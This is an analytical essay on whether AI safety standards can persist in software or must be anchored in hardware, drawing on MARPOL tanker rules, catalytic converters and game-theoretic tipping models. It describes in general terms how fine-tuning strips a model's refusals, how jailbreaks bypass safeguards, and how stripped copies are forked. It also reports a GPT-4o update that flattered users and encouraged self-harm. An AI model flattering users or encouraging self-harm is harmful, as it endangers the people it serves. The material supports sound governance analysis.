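# Whether AI safety standards can last in software or must be built into hardware

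## The argument and the terms it uses

A technical standard is an agreed specification that products or systems must meet. Some standards have spread around most of the world, partly because each country that adopts one makes it more attractive to the next. One argument holds that safety standards for artificial intelligence (AI) cannot last in the same way if they exist only in software, because users can remove the safeguards after everyone has agreed to include them. On this view, a lasting standard must be built into the chips and data centres on which AI runs.

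The physical standards behind the comparison are fairly simple engineering. After delivering its oil, a tanker needs water as ballast for the return trip. Until the 1950s, crews pumped that water into the empty cargo tanks, where it mixed with leftover oil, and captains emptied the mixture into the sea before reaching port. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995) describes one remedy. MARPOL, the international treaty on pollution from ships, requires newer large tankers to have segregated ballast tanks, which keep ballast water out of the cargo tanks. These tanks are part of the ship, so a captain cannot remove them at sea.

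A developer can train a language model to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a biological weapon, and then publish it for anyone to download. Anyone who downloads it can remove the refusals by training it a little more on examples in which it answers such requests. The rest of the model still works, and the developer will usually never know. On prominent tests of ability, downloadable models are less than a year behind the best that companies keep to themselves, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts.

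### Standards and how they spread

MARPOL contains two kinds of rule. An equipment standard specifies what a product must contain, such as the ballast tanks. A performance standard limits what a product or its operator may do. For instance, captains may discharge no more than 60 litres of oil per mile outside coastal and specially protected waters.

A network externality is the benefit that an adopter of a standard gets when others adopt it too. The economist Scott Barrett (2002), in *Towards a Better Climate Treaty*, illustrates it with the catalytic converter, which cuts pollutants such as carbon monoxide in car exhaust and works only with unleaded petrol. If one country makes converters compulsory, petrol stations in a neighbouring country start to stock unleaded fuel for the cars that cross the border. It then costs the neighbouring country less to make converters compulsory too.

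Tipping can happen when such gains accumulate. The tipping point is the level of adoption past which the rest gain by joining, without anyone forcing them. *Getting to Zero* (Barrett, 2022) gives a simple mathematical model in which each country chooses between an old technology and a new one. The cost of switching falls with *k*, the number of other countries that have already switched. Once *k* passes some threshold, a country does better to switch than to keep the old technology. If the threshold were 30 (an invented figure), a country would lose by switching alone but gain by switching after more than 30 others had.

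### Models, safeguards and compute

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which largely determine what the model produces from a given input. An open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, has weights that anyone can download, run and change. People often call such models "open source", but most of their developers don't release the training data and code. A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, runs on its provider's machines, and customers use it over a network.

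The difference between hosted and open-weight models is clearest when something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, by contrast, has been downloaded more than three million times a month, and OpenAI has no reliable way to stop people from using or sharing the copies they already have.

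Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an already trained model behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a model to write medical notes. Developers also use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, so other people can use it to undo that training. Some providers of hosted models sell fine-tuning too, but their customers work through the provider's interface and never receive the weights.

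Here, a safeguard is a feature meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help or acting harmfully. Some safeguards, such as refusing harmful requests, are trained into the model's weights. Others are separate from the weights, such as a filter that checks each request and answer and blocks the harmful ones. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the filter off.

Compute means the computing power, chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how data centre owners could help regulators, the most advanced models run on clusters of thousands to tens of thousands of specialised chips.

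### Removal, forking, bypassing and never adopting

Four different things can lie behind the complaint that a safety standard has failed.

Removal means taking the safety part out of a product after adoption while keeping the rest working. A motorist does this by cutting the catalytic converter out of a car and driving on, and a user does it by fine-tuning away a model's refusals. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also wear down a model's safeguards accidentally.

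Forking, a term from software development, means making a separate version of a program or model that no longer follows the original's rules. For example, someone might remove the refusals from one copy of a model and post the result online, where others can download it without having to remove the safeguards themselves. Ships have no real counterpart to this, because removing the ballast tanks from one tanker leaves every other tanker unchanged.

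Bypassing means getting the forbidden result while the safeguard is still in place. The usual way to do this with an AI model is jailbreaking, which means writing prompts that get round its safeguards. Jailbreaking needs no access to the weights, so hosted models are also vulnerable. A captain who pumps oily tank washings overboard from a ship with working ballast tanks is also bypassing the standard.

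The last possibility is that a developer never adopts the standard and publishes a model that had no safeguards to remove. This is a current problem in AI. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for when or how developers should release advanced open-weight models. One company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release.

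A remedy for one of these problems may not help with another. For example, keeping the weights on the provider's machines stops customers from editing them but does not prevent jailbreaking. The argument for hardware is mainly about removal and forking.

States, builders and owners also play different roles. A state joins a treaty and writes it into its own law, as Barbados did in its *Merchant Shipping Oil Pollution Prevention Regulations 2025* (2025), which include provisions on new tankers of 20,000 tonnes deadweight and above and on the protective location of segregated ballast spaces. A state can stay out of a standard, or join and then fail to inspect anything, but it does not remove the equipment itself. The firm that builds the product decides whether to fit the safety part. The owner, whether shipowner, motorist or downloader, then keeps the product for years and so has most of the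 chances to remove or bypass that part.

AI blurs these roles. Someone who downloads a model, fine-tunes it and posts the new version has become a builder, without anything like a shipyard and perhaps without a company. When a model is hosted, the provider builds it and keeps every running copy, so the customer owns nothing they could alter.

### The argument in numbered form

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

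1. Technical standards can tip to near-universal adoption.
2. A safety standard protects people only if the safety part stays in place after adoption.
3. Physical embedding keeps the safety part in place.
4. People can remove software safeguards cheaply.
5. Nothing except hardware or compute can supply the staying power that software lacks.

The argument's conclusion is that AI safety standards must be anchored in hardware. An anchor is whatever keeps a standard in force after adoption. It can be a physical part, a producer, a provider, a distributor or a law, but according to the fifth premise, the last four won't work for AI.

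The full argument has no known single author. Its parts come from three groups of writers who were mostly working on different problems: environmental treaties, open-weight models and the control of computing power.

The claim that standards can tip comes from the literature on environmental treaties, mainly Barrett's work. Barrett was looking for a climate treaty that countries would want to join, and proposed common technology standards because adoption by some countries makes adoption more attractive to others. The claim about physical embedding is less closely connected to that work. Barrett says that compliance with a car standard would be easy to monitor, but does not discuss owners who remove the part. Mitchell offers more support for the premise, noting that inspectors can look for missing tanker equipment during construction or in any port, and that a state that finds a violation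 can detain the ship. The premise therefore combines the idea that a built-in part is hard to remove with the idea that its absence is easy to see.

The second premise, that a safety part must stay in place to protect anyone, is close to a truism, and no one seems to have felt the need to argue for it. It leaves open how many copies of a product must keep the part, which matters because a single stripped copy could defeat some standards, while others could survive some losses.

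The fourth premise comes from writers on open-weight models. Casper and colleagues say that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, so protective techniques can at most make the job onerous. Tse and colleagues agree that fine-tuning can strip safeguards away, and add that nobody can close a model again once it is open. Their concession carries some weight because one of the two organisations behind their framework, Z.AI, is a Chinese company that releases open models itself. "Cheaply" here is best read as relative to the cost of making a model, which Bengio and colleagues put at hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading ones.

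The fifth premise draws on work about compute governance, the use of chips and data centres to control AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contrasts chips with data and algorithms. To use an AI chip, a person must possess it or rent time on it, and whoever possesses it can generally exclude others. Access to a published paper or dataset is harder to restrict, because people can copy it at almost no cost even after the original host has deleted it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports the same reasoning in current policy proposals, which hold that outsiders can detect, withhold and count compute in ways they cannot with a model's abilities or training data. Legal terms look weak by comparison, as Özcan and colleagues mention reports that the Chinese military used Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

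These writers claim that compute is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. The premise is the stronger claim that nothing else will work.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, comes closest to making the full argument. Gomes argues that fine-tuning easily removes safeguards, so the most promising place to intervene is the computing infrastructure. The paper discusses chips with a tamper-proof enclosure and an added processor that checks how people use them, and draws a comparison with aviation, where nearly 200 countries adopted common standards. Gomes treats hardware as the foundation but says that no single layer is sufficient, and also wants software safeguards, public oversight and legal liability to do what hardware cannot.

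The comparison between the tanker and the chip is also inexact. A ballast tank is part of the ship that the standard governs, but a chip is not part of the model, and the same weights can run on a different chip. A hardware standard for AI would therefore govern the machine, and would apply to a model only when someone ran it on a compliant machine.

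## When adoption feeds on itself, and what makes a standard last

Barrett wanted technology standards to replace the approach of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty in which industrialised countries agreed to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 per cent. A country pays for its own cuts but every country shares the benefit, so each does best if the others cut and it doesn't. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. A treaty can change this incentive by punishing countries that stay out or cheat, but Kyoto hardly did so. As Barrett points out, a country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent. But it would have had to impose this penalty on itself, and it could insist on a next target easy enough to offset the penalty.

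Getting countries to join a treaty and getting them to comply with it are separate problems. Canada joined Kyoto and promised to bring its emissions 6 per cent below their 1990 level. Its emissions in 2005 were 30 per cent above that target, according to Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008). *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* likewise distinguishes the incentives a country needs to ratify a treaty, to remain in it and to comply.

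Technology standards appealed to Barrett because they seemed to solve both problems at once. The 2002 proposal even claims that this approach "does not require that compliance be enforced". That is plausible for adoption past the tipping point, but the theory of tipping mostly doesn't address whether it also holds for keeping a safety part in place.

### Why converters and unleaded petrol spread

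Barrett gives five reasons why catalytic converters and the unleaded petrol they need spread around the world. Both became cheaper as producers made more of them and learned how to make them better. Countries that made cars or petrol met the leading markets' standards so they could sell there. Cross-border traffic also spread unleaded fuel between neighbouring countries. Demand at home helped too, since a government would struggle to explain why its citizens' health deserved less protection than that of people abroad. Finally, a country that requires converters in every car sold within its borders keeps out imported cars without them. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow this as long as foreign and domestic makers face the same requirement.

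Adoption feeding on itself explains only some of this. One very large market can be enough to make foreign car makers fit catalytic converters, no matter how few other countries require them. Costs can also fall for reasons unrelated to adoption. For solar panels, Barrett cites an estimate that research and development accounts for 59 per cent of the fall in cost, economies of scale for 22 per cent and learning by doing for 7 per cent.

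The converter is also an easier case than climate change, because the pollution it cuts is local. A country that required converters got the cleaner air itself, so it had a reason to want them whatever its neighbours did. Barrett finds it remarkable that a common standard arose for a purely local problem, but this incentive probably helped.

*Tipping Climate Negotiations* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2012) describes the switch to unleaded fuel in more detail. Getting rid of lead involved three fixed costs: finding another additive, adapting refineries and modifying engines. The United States moved first, so it found the additive and worked out the changes to engines. Japanese and European car makers exported heavily to the United States, so they had to make engines for unleaded fuel too. Other countries then had little left to pay for except adapting their refineries. Germany switched before Italy,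 and so many Germans drove to Italy on holiday that Italian refineries and petrol stations adapted several years before Italy formally adopted the fuel. Heal and Kunreuther admit that nobody has formally studied how much this lowered Italy's costs.

Barrett concedes that standards have drawbacks. Governments may choose the wrong technology, and a standard can lock countries into it. Existing petrol stations, for example, make it harder to adopt cars that run on anything else. Poorer countries may also need compensation, as they received under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Lock-in is bad for innovation, and it doesn't always make a standard last. Petrol stations help keep petrol in use as a fuel, but they don't keep catalytic converters in cars, because a car without one can still fill up.

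### How many have to move first

A tipping set is a group whose adoption is enough to make everyone else want to adopt. In the trivial case, the group is everyone but one player. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Social Reinforcement*, show that a smaller tipping set exists if there are enough players and each new adopter raises the others' gain from adopting by at least some minimum amount. Its size depends on how much a lone adopter would lose compared with how much each further adopter adds to the others' gain.

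They illustrate this with ten players. Each can stay out for a fixed payoff, or join and get 1 for every other player who has joined. If staying out pays 0.5, one player joining is enough to make the rest join. If it pays 4, five must join before the rest will follow. When players differ, the smallest group that can tip the rest is, under some simplifying assumptions, made up of the players whose adoption benefits the others most. A country with a huge car market is an obvious candidate for that group.

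Tipping can also go backwards. In another of the paper's examples, the first player gets 0.91 by staying out, the second 1.82, and so on up to 9.1 for the tenth. If something makes the tenth player join, the first joins too, because it now gets 1 by doing so. The second follows, and so on until everyone is in. The paper treats this as a stable outcome, but by its own figures the tenth player gets 9 inside and would get 9.1 outside. If that player leaves, the ninth gets 8 inside and would get 8.19 outside, so it leaves too, and the others follow in turn. Such a standard would last only while someone kept paying or pressing the tenth player to stay.

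Others don't always follow when a large player adopts early. Heal and Kunreuther note that the European Union adopted climate policies and tried to recruit others, but the rest of the world did not follow. They conclude that the EU was not a tipping set on its own, though it might have been part of one with China.

Early movers also take a risk, because they lose out if too few others follow. Barrett suggests a treaty that removes this risk. Countries first decide whether to join. The members then decide together whether to switch, and do so only if there are enough of them to pass the tipping point. After that, outsiders want to switch too. If the technology's increasing returns are too weak, the plan fails because switching is another prisoners' dilemma. Barrett proposes joint research to make the new technology cheap enough to change that.

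Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, tested some of this in the laboratory. Groups of five voted on whether to play a prisoners' dilemma or a tipping game, then played the winning game for five rounds, and did this four times. In each round, every player handed in either a red card, which helped the group, or a black one. In the prisoners' dilemma, everyone earned 10 if all five handed in red, but a player who handed in black while the other four handed in red earned 13. In the harder version of the tipping game, everyone earned only 8 if all five handed in red, but red was the better choice for a player once three others chose it.

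Every group that voted for the tipping game cooperated fully. But when it paid only 8, half the groups never chose it and kept trying for 10 in the prisoners' dilemma. Barrett and Dannenberg also made 20 groups play the tipping game without a vote. Five of them failed to coordinate, and none of those five chose the game when they could later vote. Voting probably helps groups coordinate because it shows players what the others intend to do.

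This is decent evidence that tipping can work, at least among five people in a room. It doesn't test whether adopters would keep a safety part, because the players saw everyone's choices after each round and nobody could hand in a red card and secretly take it back.

### When adoption takes time

Countries rarely adopt a technology all at once. *Strategic uncertainty, indeterminacy, and the formation of international environmental agreements* (Narita and Wagner, 2017) adds time to an earlier model of Barrett's. In the simplest version, some countries can adopt a technology now and others only later. The early group gains only if the late group follows, and the late group has no reason to adopt unless the early group has. Everyone adopting and nobody adopting are both reasonable outcomes, and which one happens depends on what the early countries expect.

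They then let any country adopt or abandon the technology at any time, at a cost that rises with the number switching in the same period. Sometimes the starting share of adopters settles the outcome: above the tipping point everyone eventually adopts, and below it everyone gives up. But there can also be a range of starting shares from which the technology could go either way. This happens when

δ² < 4*c*/*F*

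where δ is the rate at which countries discount the future, *c* is how strongly the cost of using the technology depends on the number of users, and *F* is the scale of the switching cost. Patient countries that can switch cheaply are therefore the ones whose expectations matter most. A high switching cost makes tipping more predictable, because it locks in the early adopters and reassures everyone else. Narita and Wagner suggest that governments might even prefer a less efficient technology for this reason. Long-term targets could also help, by giving countries a shared expectation about where things are heading.

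This is a problem for software standards, since software is often cheap to replace. A group of countries could agree on a standard for AI models and drop it two years later without scrapping any factories. But the switching cost in this model is the cost of giving up the whole technology. The model doesn't cover the case that matters for safety, in which a country keeps the technology but drops one part of it.

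### A worked example

In an invented example, ten states are considering a standard. Each adopter gains 2 for every other adopter and loses 9. Of that loss, 3 comes from making itself compatible with the others and 6 from the safety part, after subtracting whatever the state itself gains from being safer. A state that stays out gets 0.

If *m* other states have adopted, joining is worth 2*m* − 9. This is −1 with four others and 1 with five, so a state gains by adopting once five others have. Five states are therefore a tipping set. Each of those five loses 1 until a sixth joins, which is the risk early movers take. If all ten adopt, each gets 9.

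Now suppose that a state can take the safety part out after joining. Removal costs *r*. The others detect it with probability *p*, and the state then suffers a loss *F*. Removal saves 6 and costs *r* + *pF* on average, so the state keeps the part only if

*r* + *pF* ≥ 6

This condition does not depend on the number of adopters, because the network gain that draws a state in, 2*m*, is the same whether or not the state keeps the safety part. Tipping can therefore bring every state into a standard without giving any of them a reason to keep that part.

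If removal is free and nobody can see it, a state can plan from the start to remove the part. It then loses 3 instead of 9 by adopting, and gains overall once only two others have joined (2*m* > 3). Adoption reaches its tipping point sooner, but the standard protects nothing, so the number of countries that had signed up would be a misleading measure of its success.

Whether this matters to the states depends on how much each one's safety part protects the others. A state saves 6 by removing its part. If the part was worth 1 to each of the nine other states, they lose 9 in total. Each state does better by removing its own part, but all ten would be better off if they all kept theirs, so they again face the prisoners' dilemma that standards were meant to avoid.

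The number of adopters matters for compliance only if a state caught cheating loses access to the network. In that case *F* = 2*m*, where *m* is the number of other adopters. With nine other adopters, *F* is 18, so if removal is free, the chance of detection must be at least 1/3. The table gives the minimum chance of detection for other removal costs and network sizes. The last column is for a state or user that gains nothing from the network.

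| Cost of removal (*r*) | Nine other adopters | Five other adopters | No need for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 3/5 | even certain detection is not enough |
| 3 | 1/6 | 3/10 | even certain detection is not enough |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A higher removal cost can make up for weaker detection, and vice versa. A part that costs 3 to remove needs half as much detection as one that costs nothing to remove, and a part that costs 6 needs none. So a standard might survive with an easily removed part and good inspectors, or with no inspections and a part that is very hard to remove.

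Exclusion is also a weaker deterrent early on, because a state loses less by being excluded when there are few other adopters. Suppose that removal is free and the chance of detection is 1/2. With five other adopters, a state gets a payoff of 1 if it joins and keeps the part, but an average of 2 if it joins and strips it. The payoffs are equal with six other adopters, and keeping the part is better with seven or more. A standard that will eventually enforce itself may therefore first have to get through a period when states do better by cheating.

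The last column of the table is the most worrying for AI. Someone running a downloaded model alone on their own computer may not need anyone else's cooperation, so they would lose nothing by being shut out. They would keep the safeguard only if it were very hard or expensive to remove, or if removing it brought a punishment unconnected with the network, such as a fine or prison. The people who most want help with a weapon may be among those who care least about staying compatible with others.

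### Separability

In the example, removal leaves the whole network gain intact. That isn't true of every product. Separability is the share of the benefits of adopting a standard that an adopter keeps after removing the safety part, assuming that nobody notices. If *s* is the separability, then

*s* = benefits without the safety part ÷ benefits with it

These are the benefits that made the standard worth adopting, which in the example means the network gain. They don't include the cost saved by removal, any punishment, or the state's own gain from being safer, which the figure of 6 already takes into account. A user who removes the part keeps all of these benefits if *s* = 1 and none of them if *s* = 0.

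With lower separability, a state that removes the part loses (1 − *s*) × 2*m* even if it gets away with it. If others catch it and exclude it, it also loses the remaining *s* × 2*m*. The condition for keeping the part becomes

*r* + (1 − *s*)2*m* + *ps*2*m* ≥ 6

If there are nine other adopters and removal is free and undetectable, the state keeps the safety part only if *s* is 2/3 or less, meaning that removal must destroy at least a third of what the state gets from the network. In this case a bigger network does help keep the part in place without inspectors, because the state has more to lose by breaking the product.

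Separability is different from the cost of removal. A product might work perfectly well without a welded part that is very expensive to remove, or be useless without one that comes off with a screwdriver.

The catalytic converter, the usual example of a standard that tipped, has high separability because a car runs without it and can still use the network of petrol stations. A tanker's ballast tanks would be far more expensive to remove, and inspectors can see whether they are there, so *r* and *p* protect them better than they protect the converter. But the tanks are also separable, since a tanker without them could still carry oil.

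The unleaded petrol itself has much lower separability. Its safety feature is the absence of lead, so a motorist who wanted to undo it would have to find lead and add it to the tank. The same goes for a refrigerator designed around a substitute for ozone-destroying chemicals. Its owner would have to replace the substitute with the old chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol restricts their production.

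A language model's trained refusals are more like the converter, since the model can still write code and translate letters without them. With *s* close to 1, only the effort and expense of removing the safeguard, and the chance and consequences of being caught, discourage people from removing it.

None of these conditions requires the safeguard to be physical. A physical part is often harder to remove and its absence easier to notice, but a badly attached part that nobody inspects does no better than software. Software could also meet the conditions if removing the safeguard broke something the user needed, or if other people's systems would not connect to altered copies.

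### How far to trust the example

The example assumes that the other states will exclude a cheat. But each adopter gains 2 from every other adopter, so if they exclude one of the ten, each of the remaining nine loses 2. If four have stripped their safety parts and are excluded, the standard survives, because the remaining six still get 1 each. If five are excluded, the remaining five get −1 each and would do better to leave, so the standard collapses.

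Barrett describes the same difficulty with real treaties, where punishments usually become less credible as they become more severe. Kyoto allowed its members to suspend a cheating country's right to trade emission permits. Suspending a large seller would have raised the price of permits, so the countries buying them had a reason to object. WTO penalties are more credible. When the United States broke the rules with tariffs on steel in 2002, the European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the coming presidential election. The United States dropped its tariffs before the European ones took effect.

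The Montreal Protocol is the best case for exclusion. Its members threatened to ban trade in ozone-destroying chemicals, and in products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Countries believed the threat, partly because a ban would have stopped production from moving to non-members. By Barrett's account, the members never had to carry it out. But Barrett says trade penalties must also reach countries that join a treaty and then fail to comply. Otherwise countries could avoid the obligation by joining, much as a state in the worked example can join and then strip the safety part.

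More recent work is less encouraging. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, studied agreements that tie cooperation on trade to cooperation on a problem such as climate change. In theory, linking the two at best creates another coordination game, in which players may still fail to coordinate. In the laboratory, linking sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, depending on how much players stood to gain from trade compared with the other issue.

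The figure of 6 should count only what the state would get back by removing the safety part. Money already spent on building the part is gone either way, so only continuing costs tempt people to remove it. Ballast tanks cost money to build, and they also take up space that could carry cargo on every voyage. A refusal in an AI model costs its user almost nothing to run, but the user loses out each time the model declines to do something they want. Most people rarely run into this, so they have little reason to remove the refusal. Someone who wants exactly the forbidden help could gain far more than 6 by removing it.

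The example also simplifies detection by allowing only one chance of catching a cheat, whereas real inspections can be repeated. If each inspection has a 10 per cent chance of finding a missing part, four independent inspections have about a 34 per cent chance of finding it at least once, slightly more than the 1/3 needed above. This overstates the deterrent a little, because a cheat caught on the fourth inspection has already benefited from some of the savings.

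In practice, an owner usually removes the part, not the state that adopted the standard, so treating them as one actor is a larger simplification. A government may welcome cleaner air while a motorist sees only the cost of replacing a broken converter. Excluding the motorist's country from a treaty would then punish the wrong party. The penalty has to fall on whoever can remove the part, and the government has to be willing to check for removal.

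Some states want the safety part for its own sake, which changes the result a good deal. If a state's gain from safety covers the part's cost of 6, its net cost for the part is 0 and it keeps the part without being threatened. Suppose five of the ten states are like this. Adoption then costs each of them only the 3 for compatibility, so each wants to join once two others have. Once all five have joined, the standard becomes worthwhile for the other five, which still face the full cost of 9. If a state values safety enough to cover the 3 for compatibility as well, it loses nothing by going first.

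States that care about safety can therefore start a standard and carry it past the tipping point. States that join later may do so only for the benefits of the network. Those states need another reason to keep the standard's safety requirements, and joining doesn't show that they have one.

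## How physical standards are kept in place, and how they are removed

According to the third premise, a safety part stays in place because it is physically built into the product. Oil tankers are an unusually good test of this, because MARPOL applied a performance standard and an equipment standard to the same ships.

### Two rules for the same ships

After a tanker delivers its cargo, about 0.4 per cent of the oil still clings to the insides of its tanks, or 400 tons per voyage on an average ship. Mitchell estimates that tankers once deliberately discharged a million tons or more into the sea each year, and says this put about twice as much oil into the ocean as accidents did.

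Under MARPOL's performance standard, captains within 50 miles of a coast may release only water that leaves no visible trace of oil on the surface. Farther out, they must discharge less than 60 litres of oil per mile. They must also keep the total for each ballast voyage below 1/15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity, which is by far the strictest limit. A ship with 400 tons of clinging oil carries about 100,000 tons of cargo, so its captain may discharge less than 7 tons. Full compliance would have cut this pollution by about 98 per cent, whether or not ships had separate ballast tanks.

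The equipment standard depends on when a ship was built. Large tankers built before 1980 needed either segregated ballast tanks or crude oil washing, a system that cleans the cargo tanks with oil instead of seawater. Those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated ballast tanks, and later ones needed both.

Separate tanks added about $5 million to the cost of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, and brought shipowners no economic benefit. Careful operation, by contrast, could save up to $17,000 per voyage by wasting less oil. Most shipping states opposed the equipment standard, but accepted it largely to head off an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. The industry generally supported the discharge limits, which oil companies had helped to propose.

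In *Regime Design Matters*, Mitchell found that compliance with the equipment standard was "dramatically higher" than with the discharge limits, even though the industry preferred the limits.

This comparison is strong because both standards applied to the same countries over the same period, and both gave people strong economic reasons to cheat. Differences in national wealth or public concern about the sea therefore can't explain why a country's ships obeyed one standard and broke the other. Mitchell attributes the difference in compliance to how the treaty's designers had set up each standard.

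Figures for the later fleet fit this finding. The National Research Council's *Oil in the Sea III* (2003), an American scientific review, reports that more than two-thirds of the tanker fleet in 1999 had separate ballast tanks or double hulls. It also reports that 64 per cent of tanker tonnage was then under 20 years old, and so was built after the requirement for separate tanks began. The two shares are roughly what one would expect if nearly all the ships that needed the tanks had them. The check is rough because the requirement did not cover small tankers and some older ships also had separate tanks.

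Captains broke discharge limits even when obeying them could save $17,000 a voyage, probably because the saving was the value of the recovered oil, which belonged to the owner of the cargo. An oil company carrying its own crude got that money back, but an independent shipowner carrying someone else's oil had to do the extra work, perhaps for nothing. Mitchell notes that oil companies especially liked the 1/15,000 limit because it forced independent owners to conserve oil.

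One weakness of the comparison is that equipment is also easier for researchers to count. They can look up which ships have separate tanks, but they have to estimate how much oil captains discharge at night in mid-ocean. The gap in compliance is probably real, but the equipment figures are more reliable.

### Why owners fitted the tanks

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body that oversees MARPOL, could not make anyone obey either standard because it has no powers of enforcement (U.S. Naval Institute, 1991). Compliance depended on what individual states could see and do, and Mitchell attributes the equipment standard's success to four differences in this respect.

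The equipment was easier to check, because inspectors could look for it at the shipyard or in any port. Catching an illegal discharge near the coast required a patrol aircraft or ship to be in the right place soon after it happened. The 1/15,000 limit was easier to check in principle, because a tanker that arrived to load with clean tanks had almost certainly dumped its residue at sea. But the inspectors who could notice this worked in oil-exporting countries, which had less reason to care than the countries whose beaches the oil reached.

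The penalties were also stronger and more credible. If a ship broke the 60-litre limit, only the courts of its flag state, the country where its owner had registered it, could prosecute. This often led to no penalty, according to Crist (2003) in *Cost Savings Stemming from Non-Compliance with International Environmental Regulations*, a study for the OECD, because some flag states run their registries purely to earn money and others can't afford to supervise their fleets. A port that found equipment missing, however, could detain the ship until it no longer threatened the sea. A detained tanker earns nothing, so its owner loses money before any court hears the case.

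The equipment standard cost governments little to enforce because it used existing institutions. Classification societies, the private bodies that inspect and certify ships, already checked that hulls were sound and could look at the ballast tanks on the same visit. However, the societies compete for clients, and Crist reports that some cut corners to keep them.

Finally, the equipment prevented violations, whereas the discharge limits could only deter them. A ship that carries ballast water in separate tanks has no oily ballast to get rid of, but without those tanks, the captain has to decide on every voyage whether to follow the rules.

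It also helped that little of the tanks' cost was ongoing, since owners are tempted to remove equipment that keeps costing them money. The National Research Council assumes that tankers of 125,000 to 175,000 tonnes make 15 voyages a year. Over 25 years such a ship would make 375 voyages, and at $1,500 each the tanks would add about $560,000 to its running costs, or a tenth of the tanks' total cost. An owner who later converted the tanks to carry cargo could recover only part of that and would have to pay a shipyard to rebuild the vessel.

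The owner's main temptation to cheat therefore comes at the shipyard, before the part exists, and inspectors can watch for cheating there.

### What being physical adds

Any of Mitchell's four causes can also apply to a safety feature in software. A port inspector might be able to check a setting in a ship's computer as easily as a tank, and could detain the ship if the setting was wrong. But several facts about tankers made the four causes much easier to bring about.

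Removing the tanks requires major work in a shipyard, where other people would see it. Few shipyards can build a large tanker, and each tanker takes many months to build. An authority that supervises those yards can therefore check nearly every new one.

Tankers also last for decades, so one decision at the shipyard settles what equipment a ship will have for most of its life. But this makes equipment standards slow to take effect. In 1999, nearly 20 years after the requirement for separate ballast tanks began, about a third of crude oil tankers still carried ballast in their cargo tanks, and MARPOL let single-hulled ships sail until they were 30 years old. Such a delay may be tolerable for oil pollution, but it is badly suited to a fast-changing technology.

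Finally, nobody can copy a tanker cheaply, so an owner who removed the tanks from one ship would still have to pay the full cost of removing them from the next.

Physical form alone doesn't provide all of these advantages. MARPOL also allowed some tankers to set aside "dedicated clean ballast tanks", which could share pumps and pipes with the cargo system. Segregated tanks have no connection with that system. Both kinds of tank are made of steel, but keeping oil out of the ballast depends much more on the crew when the pipes are shared.

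A ship's design also affects how much harm cheating can do. The National Research Council estimated that a crude oil tanker whose monitoring equipment was broken or deliberately bypassed discharged 38 tonnes of oil a year if it had separate tanks or a double hull. Its totals imply nearly 500 tonnes a year for a tanker without them, about 13 times as much. The tanks therefore still prevent most of the pollution when the crew ignores the other rules.

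But 38 tonnes is still far more than the 0.08 tonnes the review expects from a compliant ship of the same kind. The remaining oil comes from washing the cargo tanks. Separate ballast tanks do not prevent this, so other equipment has to catch the oil, and that equipment is much easier to bypass.

### Oily-water separators

Oil and water also collect in the bottom of a ship's engine room. MARPOL requires tankers over 150 gross tons, and other ships over 400, to have a separator that takes the oil out before the crew pumps the water overboard. They must also have a monitor that records how much oil is left in the water. On ships over 10,000 gross tons, an alarm should sound and the discharge should stop if the oil content reaches 15 parts per million.

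The separator requirement is an equipment standard in the same treaty and applies to many of the same ships. Inspectors can see whether the separator is there, but crews often bypass it by leaving it installed and discharging the waste without using it.

The costs help to explain why. Crist puts the typical cost of a ship's environmental equipment at about $30,000 a year, including maintenance and repairs. An operator who skimps on maintenance saves some of this at first, but then the equipment breaks down and untreated waste builds up on board. The operator must either pay a port from $20 to more than $115 per cubic metre to take the waste, or dump it illegally. In Crist's examples, dumping saves between about $50,000 and nearly $400,000 a year. Fuel sludge, the thick residue from cleaning a ship's heavy fuel oil, makes up the largest share of illegal discharges.

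The temptation therefore recurs throughout the ship's life and tends to grow as the ship ages. It is also stronger when business is bad. Crist calculates that if shipping rates fall 30 per cent below operating costs, complying with environmental rules could take 11 to 15 per cent of an older ship's revenue. Breaking these rules also doesn't directly endanger the ship, its crew or its cargo, so an operator has little selfish reason to follow them.

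Crist estimates that 10 to 15 per cent of the world fleet, or 5,000 to 7,500 ships, persistently broke the environmental rules. Port inspectors found at least one breach of the rules on storing and disposing of oil on nearly half the ships they examined, but many of these breaches were minor or accidental.

A small share of ships can cause most of the pollution. The National Research Council assumed that between 90 and 99 per cent of tankers complied with the discharge rules, depending on their size. On that assumption, about 8 per cent of tankers broke the rules and discharged 29,381 of the 36,437 tonnes of oil released from cargo tanks each year, or 81 per cent. The Council took its compliance rates from an earlier IMO study and raised them because ports had begun to inspect ships more closely. It did not measure them, so the 81 per cent only illustrates how concentrated the harm might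 be.

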